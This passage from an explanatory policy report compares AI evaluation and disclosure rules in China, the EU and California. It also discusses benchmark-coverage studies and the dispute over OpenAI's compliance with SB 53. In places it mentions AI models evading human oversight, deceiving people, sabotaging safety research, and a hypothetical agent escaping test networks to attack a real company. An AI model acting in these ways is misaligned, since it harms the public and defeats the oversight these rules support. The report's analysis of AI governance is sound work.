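If other companies' software accesses the service directly, the information belongs in the technical documentation. In either case, the assessor only has to check that the information is in the pages or documents. These are process checks, like AI Verify's transparency items, although here the assessor looks at what users can see rather than at internal policies.

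The standard doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. A provider whose model failed 9% of the test questions could probably satisfy the item on limitations by writing "answers may contain errors". It doesn't have to publish its score or name the subjects on which the model did badly. The assessor also doesn't ask users whether they understood the information.

The foundation model is the general-purpose model on which a company builds its service. Naming it prominently is optional under the standard, but the CAC largely makes up for this by requiring services that have already launched to show the filed model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Anyone can check within a minute whether a service shows this information.

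For one related item, the assessor also tests the product itself. If a chatbot uses people's messages for training, users must be able to turn this off, for instance within four clicks of the main screen. The assessor tries the setting and checks that the status changes to "not collecting". This is a stricter check than reading a privacy policy, but a changed status doesn't prove that the company has stopped using the messages.

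### The regulator's own tests and the public register

A provider has to pass more than its own tests. In Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024 described two procedures. The older one, for registering algorithms, is largely a formality, but in the newer one, for large generative models, the authorities run their own tests.

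Under the newer procedure, the provider submits its self-assessment report, service agreement, rules for annotating data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also creates accounts for the provincial office of the CAC to try the model before launch. There is no official information about what the authorities ask, but all the interviewees expected content to be the main concern. If the authorities are dissatisfied, the provider adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes more than once.

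Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes a requirement to register the assessment with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept it until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, because a provider that can't complete its filing can't properly launch. But they contradict each other on some points, and the procedure was still changing.

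Provincial offices often expect more than the published minimum, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company. It recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97% on the questions a model should refuse. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it benefits if the requirements seem strict. But if NetEase is right, a provider can't learn from the published pass marks what score it needs.

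Beijing has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The number of filed services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's official notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that directly use a filed model had registered separately with local offices.

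The register includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. It shows that a service has completed its filing, but not how many questions the model answered acceptably or how many attempts the service needed. The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many services the assessment has delayed or kept off the market.

The CAC also acts against services after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, it took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. This figure does not show how many of those products had skipped the assessment and how many had passed it but caused problems anyway.

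### Should the tests stay confidential?

The Interim Measures require everyone involved in assessments and inspections to protect the trade secrets and personal information they learn about. There are two good arguments for also keeping the tests and results confidential. If the questions became public, developers could train their models on the answers, and the score would no longer measure how a model handles unfamiliar questions. Providers may also report weaknesses more frankly if competitors and journalists won't read about them. TC260-003 allowed providers to report that they failed a requirement and describe how they planned to meet it.

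The argument for keeping test questions secret works well for the authorities' own tests but poorly for the provider's, because the provider writes its own question bank and so knows every question. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and doesn't require the final test to use different questions. Keeping the provider's questions from the public does little to make the score more reliable, although it may prevent people from using them to provoke harmful answers.

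Keeping security assessment reports confidential probably doesn't make providers much more candid. The regulator who reads the report also decides whether the service can launch, so a provider has a strong reason to make its results look good. Outside researchers might notice if a provider's question bank were suspiciously easy, but they never see it. The EU has a similar problem, since its AI Office also receives evaluation reports that the public doesn't see in full.

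The more serious objection is to what the test treats as safe. Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes the Interim Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. Much of this concern is political, so an accurate answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could fail for harming the national image, while a model that avoids the subject could pass. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* warns that political requirements increasingly shape how AI systems are designed and operated. Keeping the question banks and keyword lists secret protects these requirements from criticism, because publishing them would show in detail what the authorities don't want people to read.

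Part of the assessment is censorship, but many of its criteria, such as those on discrimination, privacy and defamation, would be reasonable anywhere. A single score of 93% covers both kinds of criteria, so readers can't tell from it how often a model produces discriminatory content and how often it criticises the government.

The CAC could publish each model's score for each group of risks, along with the number of questions and the date, without revealing any of the questions. Users could then compare how well chatbots avoid discrimination or protect privacy. They would have to read the score for "socialist core values" differently, because a high score could partly mean that the chatbot withholds accurate information.

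## Evaluation reports for general-purpose models in the European Union

Like China, the European Union has developers test their own AI models and give the detailed results to a regulator. But it sets no pass marks, and developers don't need approval before releasing a model. The rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

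### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must:

- keep technical documentation, including "the results of its evaluation" in the wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
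- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The first two duties don't apply to free and open-source models, unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

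Two annexes list what the documentation must contain. Annex XI, for the authorities, covers the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it adds the evaluation methods and results. The list for businesses, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, includes the model's intended tasks, release date and acceptable uses, but not evaluation results. It entitles a company building a medical chatbot to know how much text the model accepts at once, but not how often the model invented facts in tests. The company could argue that it needs that figure to understand the model's limitations.

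### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into documents with defined contents. It is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content and is also voluntary. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

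The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which providers use to record the required information and see who is entitled to each item. The form has fields for the model's size, licence, intended uses, training data and energy consumption, among other things. It has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 mentions them, so the provider of a smaller model could complete the form without reporting any tests.

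For models with systemic risk, the safety and security chapter also requires a framework and a model report. The framework sets out how a company handles these risks in general, including which results it would consider unacceptable. The model report applies the framework to one model and explains why the company thinks it can release that model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what a framework based mainly on this chapter could look like.

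The table shows who receives what if a provider has signed the Code.

| Information | AI Office | Businesses building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | Only the items meant for them | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content | As published | As published | Yes |
| Framework for systemic risks | In full | No right to it | A summary, if necessary |
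| Model report, with evaluation results | In full | No right to it | A summary, if necessary |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | No right to them | No duty to publish |

### From a test to a published summary

Suppose that a fictional company, Norvik, is about to release a model that is good at writing software. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

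- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Norvik has to examine whether its model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Under its framework, the risk is unacceptable if a model can take over at least half of a set of simulated company networks without human help.

Norvik chooses a test with 40 such networks. The Code tells it to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by providing suitable tools and enough computing power, because a determined attacker would do the same. With one attempt at each network, the model takes over six of the 40, or 15%. This is far below the threshold, but an attacker can try more than once. If the model has a 15% chance at every network and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

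1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80

The same model is then far above the threshold. Norvik's framework didn't specify the number of attempts, so the company could see both results before choosing the convenient one.

The model report should disclose this choice. It must describe the tasks, how Norvik ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to confirm a success rate of 15%, but an expert could see from them whether the model failed because a network was well defended or because one of its tools was broken.

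Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. Norvik can do without them only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and found nobody suitable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the AI Act doesn't mandate third-party evaluations, so the Code is stricter here than the law.

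Norvik has to submit the report by the time it releases the model. It may take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim version that explains why it considers the release acceptable. It doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The public may learn very little of this. Norvik must publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it can describe the results in general terms. A sentence saying that the model stayed below the company's threshold for cyberattacks might be enough. Norvik has good reason to keep the details of the 40 networks secret, because later models could train on them. But the number of attempts wouldn't help an attacker, and readers can't interpret the result without it.

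### Do popular benchmarks test for the right risks?

Norvik built its test around a risk named in the Code. Developers often report results from general benchmarks instead. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well these benchmarks match the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and nine propensities (tendencies such as making up facts).

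The researchers read the public documentation of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to see which benchmarks the companies used. They selected five of these benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very difficult academic questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total.

Experts then labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Three language models labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then used it to label the remaining questions. The table shows some of the results. The last column averages the six benchmarks' shares, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. The shares add up to more than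 100% because a question could have several labels.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
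| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Carrying out AI research | 0 | 0% |

The benchmarks also contained no questions on whether models collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

Some of the larger numbers are hard to believe. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing whether a model tends to use its capabilities in harmful ways. But a wrong answer to a difficult academic question shows a lack of knowledge, not a tendency to cause harm. This benchmark accounts for nearly all of the 12.4% in the table. The total is probably inflated as well. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, accounts for 115,700 questions, but its test set has only about 14,000. Most of the others appear to be practice questions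 that come with it.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks. They put coverage at 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% figure is misleading because it mostly counts questions about made-up facts and bias. Only 0.3% of the questions deal with manipulation, persuasion or deception.

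These errors make the benchmarks look more relevant than they are, so the finding that the benchmarks don't cover important risks still holds. The choice of benchmarks weakens that finding somewhat, because the researchers left out coding tests and SecureBio's biology tests, even though their review of the biology tests had found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They also acknowledge that companies have outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run more specialised evaluations. The study therefore shows that a provider can't meet the Code's requirements with popular question-and-answer benchmarks alone, but it doesn't show that developers fail to test for loss of control.

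To test whether a model would evade oversight, a tester has to give it a task, the necessary tools and an opportunity to hide what it is doing. Multiple-choice questions can't test this, no matter how many the tester asks.

Even a well-chosen test loses its value as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses this in a formula for how well a question distinguishes between leading models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

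Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the leading models, and the function φ is highest when the two are equal. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance because it has leaked into training data. d is close to zero if every model can answer the question or if the question has leaked completely. Once Norvik's models can take over all 40 networks, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

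### Twelve requirements with benchmarks and six without

COMPL-AI, the benchmark suite mentioned earlier that tests whether chatbots deny being human, works in the opposite direction. Its developers, at ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, started with the AI Act and looked for tests that fit. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERA* that COMPL-AI translates the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of them to public benchmarks.

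The other six requirements have no benchmark score. Two of them, explainability and corrigibility (whether people can correct the system), have no agreed technical definition. Environmental impact is easier to define, and COMPL-AI covers it with a form about the resources used in training. COMPL-AI's developers say it is not official software for checking legal compliance.

Quériaux and colleagues describe how the French bank BNP Paribas used such scores to decide whether to deploy models. One model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, and a reviewer asked which tests had produced that number. Someone had to search a 209-line log to find out that the score was based on ten answers. If the score is the share of correct answers, five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%, which a reviewer could not have known from the 0.50 alone.

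The team, most of whom work at the bank, built a dashboard that lets reviewers open a score and see the tests and answers behind it. In a trial, the average time for an assessment fell from 56 to 30 seconds with the dashboard. The trial had only ten participants, mostly researchers, and they all did the two conditions in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, a similar dashboard would suit the model reports, because the AI Office would find it much easier to question a score if it could see the answers.

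### Scoring what companies disclose

Some researchers have tested providers' disclosures as well as their models. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity technology company, compared 39 models for use in German public administration. They tested how well the models summarise documents and answer questions, and scored how much the providers had published about each model.

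The evaluation used 20 questions derived from the Model Documentation Form and one on whether the provider had signed the Code. On each question, a model received 0 points for no information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear, verifiable information, so the maximum was 42. Two researchers scored the models from providers' websites, model cards and technical papers. An AI agent then scored them again, and a team member reviewed the 27.4% of cases in which its scores differed from the researchers'.

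The 39 models scored between 18 and 38, with an average of 26.9. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the AI Act in mind, scored highest. Providers earned 97% of the available points for describing a model's architecture and basic properties, but only 48% for training data and 12% for computing power and energy. Only one model had a description of the types of AI system it was suitable for.

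Dalerci and colleagues report that models from signatories of the Code scored slightly higher on average than other models, 27.6 against 26.3. But one of the scored questions is whether the provider signed the Code, which is worth 2 points. Without that question, the signatories' average falls to 25.6, below that of the other providers. The researchers attribute the signatories' lead to better information about permitted and intended uses, and don't mention the effect of this question.

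A low MÖVE score isn't evidence of a breach, because providers must give most of the information on the form to the authorities or to business customers, and they can do so privately. Many of the 39 models also came out before the rules applied. Providers score higher by publishing more than the law requires, which is useful to a German ministry that wants to choose a model without first asking 13 providers for documents. None of the 21 questions is about evaluation results, so a provider could score 42 while keeping all its tests secret.

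The Foundation Model Transparency Index does ask about tests. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Several concern evaluation:

- whether the company published evaluations of the model's capabilities and risks when it released the model;
- whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat them;
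- which outside organisations tested the model before release;
- how much the test questions overlap with the training data.

Companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most companies disclosed evaluations but gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much the test data overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot judge whether the reported results are inflated.

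The average had been 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies that disclose little. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores on the index reflect effort as well as openness. Seven companies prepared their own transparency reports, and the researchers collected the information on the other six themselves. Companies that prepared a report and responded to questions scored considerably higher. Every indicator has equal weight, so a company gains as much from publishing an organisational chart as from naming the outsiders who tested its model for dangerous capabilities. IBM's score of 95 means that it disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe, since a company could earn a point for publishing alarming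 results.

### Public summaries of training data

Article 53 requires every provider to publish only one document, a summary of the model's training content. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers must list their main sources, including the largest 10% of the web domains from which they collected data, with a lower requirement for small companies. California's Assembly Bill 2013, a similar law for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, prescribes no template. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" on their websites, covering matters such as the sources of the data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information.

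Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined what companies posted under the Californian law. OpenAI published a short document listing its sources as publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services and said that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law.

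The researchers identify three gaps between such disclosures and their purpose. They call the first a specification gap, meaning that the law doesn't require the information needed to achieve its goal. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book. OpenAI's and Google's statements don't help her. She might learn from a European summary that the company collected data from a website that hosts pirated books, but not whether hers was among them. She would need to enter the title or a passage and get a yes or no, but no current law requires companies to offer such a search. Even then, a search for exact wording could miss a paraphrase or translation.

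The enforcement gap is wider in California than in Europe. Assembly Bill 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general could probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show that the missing disclosure itself caused a financial loss, which is difficult even for an author whose book the company used. An honest disclosure, however, could lead to a much more expensive copyright case against the company.

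The Commission can impose far larger fines, but it would also struggle to check whether a summary is true, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a training dataset by questioning the finished model. Shen and colleagues compare the problem with American nutrition labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure. Measuring vitamins in food is much easier than verifying the contents of a training dataset, but when the US food regulator took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later gave up such checks.

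Finally, there is an impact gap, because even a true and complete disclosure may not change what anyone does. If all the good models were trained on much the same web pages, a customer who objects to that data has no good alternative. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After sesame became a mandatory allergen on American food labels, more products listed it, since manufacturers risked little by over-reporting. Google's statement that its data "may include" several sensitive categories could have a similar effect, because it is hard to disprove and gives readers little to act on.

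xAI did not want to make even this kind of disclosure. In 2025 it sued to block the Californian law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. According to the complaint, the law gives competitors a roadmap to how xAI trains its models. That is difficult to reconcile with the statements from OpenAI and Google, from which a competitor would learn almost nothing, although a court could decide that the law demands more than they provided. xAI's other argument, that the law doesn't explain how the information would help consumers, is more convincing. Shen and colleagues make much the same point, but they conclude that legislators should require more useful disclosures.

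### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines, with the same maximum as under the marking rules, and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Enforcement begins in 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

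Access to the model matters most for evaluation reports because everything else the AI Office receives depends on the company's choices or on evaluators the company selected. With access, the Office could repeat Norvik's test with ten attempts per network instead of one and compare the results. But Norvik wrote the threshold itself, so to act on a bad result, the Office would have to argue that the threshold was too lenient or that the test didn't meet the state of the art that Article 55 requires.

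The Commission may have less power over accidents during testing. Suppose an AI agent running on Norvik's model escapes from the simulated networks and attacks a real company. Norvik could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This argument would be weaker if Norvik was already selling the model. If the model was unreleased, the AI Office might have no report on it, because a model report is due only on release.

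## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and what their assessments found. The act lets the developer choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide which results are acceptable, but then requires it to follow its own rules. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

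SB 53 is the modest successor to SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. A committee analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch". According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 to hire an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final text.

### Which developers the act covers

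AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. This is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 calculations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the act applies.

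Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
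| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model as powerful as any rival's and publish only the company's website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

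California's penalty is small by European standards. For a company with revenue of just over $500 million, a European fine of 3% of turnover would be about $15 million, equal to the penalty for 15 violations in California. Only the California attorney general can sue for it.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

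- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Bias in hiring and false information about elections are outside the act, however many people they affect.

### What large developers publish

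A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, reviews those steps before a release, uses third parties, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

The "describes how" requirement is weak, because a company can meet it by writing that it will consider outside evaluators case by case. The act also doesn't require thresholds to be numbers, and it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to act on a "significant" increase in risk than a promise to act at 50%.

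When it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report. Besides the basic facts, the report must summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company carried out under its framework;
- their results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps the company took to follow the framework.

The company may put all this in a system card, the longer document that many developers publish with a new model anyway.

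The model from Norvik, the fictional developer in the European example, stayed below the company's threshold with one attempt at each simulated network but would have far exceeded it with ten. In California, Norvik could report in one sentence that it tested the model for cyberattacks, that the result was below its threshold, and that one outside firm took part. A reader would not learn that the result depended on the number of attempts. No court has yet ruled on how much detail a summary needs.

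Norvik may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This helps investigators, who will know that a complete version exists and roughly what was removed.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries matter because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before outsiders can. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. No Californian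 authority routinely receives full test results for any model, released or not, whereas the EU's AI Office receives the complete model reports of companies that have signed its code.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about the act began five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own safety rules and therefore violated the act.

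The rules were in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

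OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

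Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on two separate questions:

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A high cybersecurity rating is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Both conditions are necessary | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI was in the clear only in the bottom right-hand cell, so it had to be right about both the wording and the model.

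Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording of the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the model's long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

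OpenAI also dealt with uncertainty differently in the two ratings. It wrote in its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied that rating's safeguards anyway. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, yet it concluded that no further safeguards were necessary for that risk. OpenAI could answer that its proxy tests gave a clear result. Still, the principle of being careful when the evidence is unclear can't justify both a cautious rule for one risk and a more relaxed rule for another.

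The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, with little to guide it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is unclear whether they would read a safety framework the same way.

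The more awkward problem is that the act gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because specific promises leave them more exposed. A company that had never promised safeguards against deception would have had no such promise to break. OpenAI could even have changed the rule before releasing the model, since a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the act's demands as a low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

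The act did give outsiders grounds to challenge companies. Before 2026, a company that departed from its framework broke only a voluntary promise. Now a small non-profit can compare two public documents and make an accusation with legal consequences.

### Risk tiers missing from the system cards

The Midas Project's next accusation was easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards.

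The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no such tiers. Anyone can confirm this by searching the documents, without interpreting an ambiguous sentence or measuring a model's autonomy.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. Under the older framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating. But the Midas Project says that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk OpenAI had been warning about.

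OpenAI's position looks weaker here than in February. It may have assigned the tiers privately, and so could have followed its framework, but the act would still require it to publish a summary of those assessments and their results.

### Changes that companies don't point out

Holding a company to its framework also requires knowing when the framework changes. SB 53 requires a company to justify each material change, but not to list the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from what companies say about their own revisions.

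Zhu, at the University of Oxford, collected every public version he could retrieve of the safety frameworks of 12 developers, 43 versions in all. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change was material if it altered, for example, the threshold, the scope of a commitment, who had to act, or how firmly the company bound itself. For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu then sorted each change into one of three classes:

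- announced, if a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction;
- partly announced, if the account named the commitment or the kind of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change;
- silent, if the account didn't identify it at all.

The eight accounts covered 392 material changes, of which 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. This gives two rates:

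- Strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%
- Lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
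| All eight revisions | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% |

xAI isn't in the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions.

Some of the changes affect the tests themselves. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to enabling external research and government access. In the next version, this became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and the changelog's 12 items do not include this change.

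When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document in 75% of cases. By the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all changes loosened a framework. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

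The coding is the study's weak point. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass and most of the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items and agreed with him only moderately on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. The agreement scores were about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes, so the headline figure could be a few points too high and the lenient figure of 30% is safer.

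SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to prove anything.

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list each material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, would already provide most of this information. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest one, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written accounts didn't mention two of them. Word processors produce redlines automatically, so effort is a poor excuse for not publishing one. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, though, so a reader could still miss the important ones in a long document.

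### What California can verify

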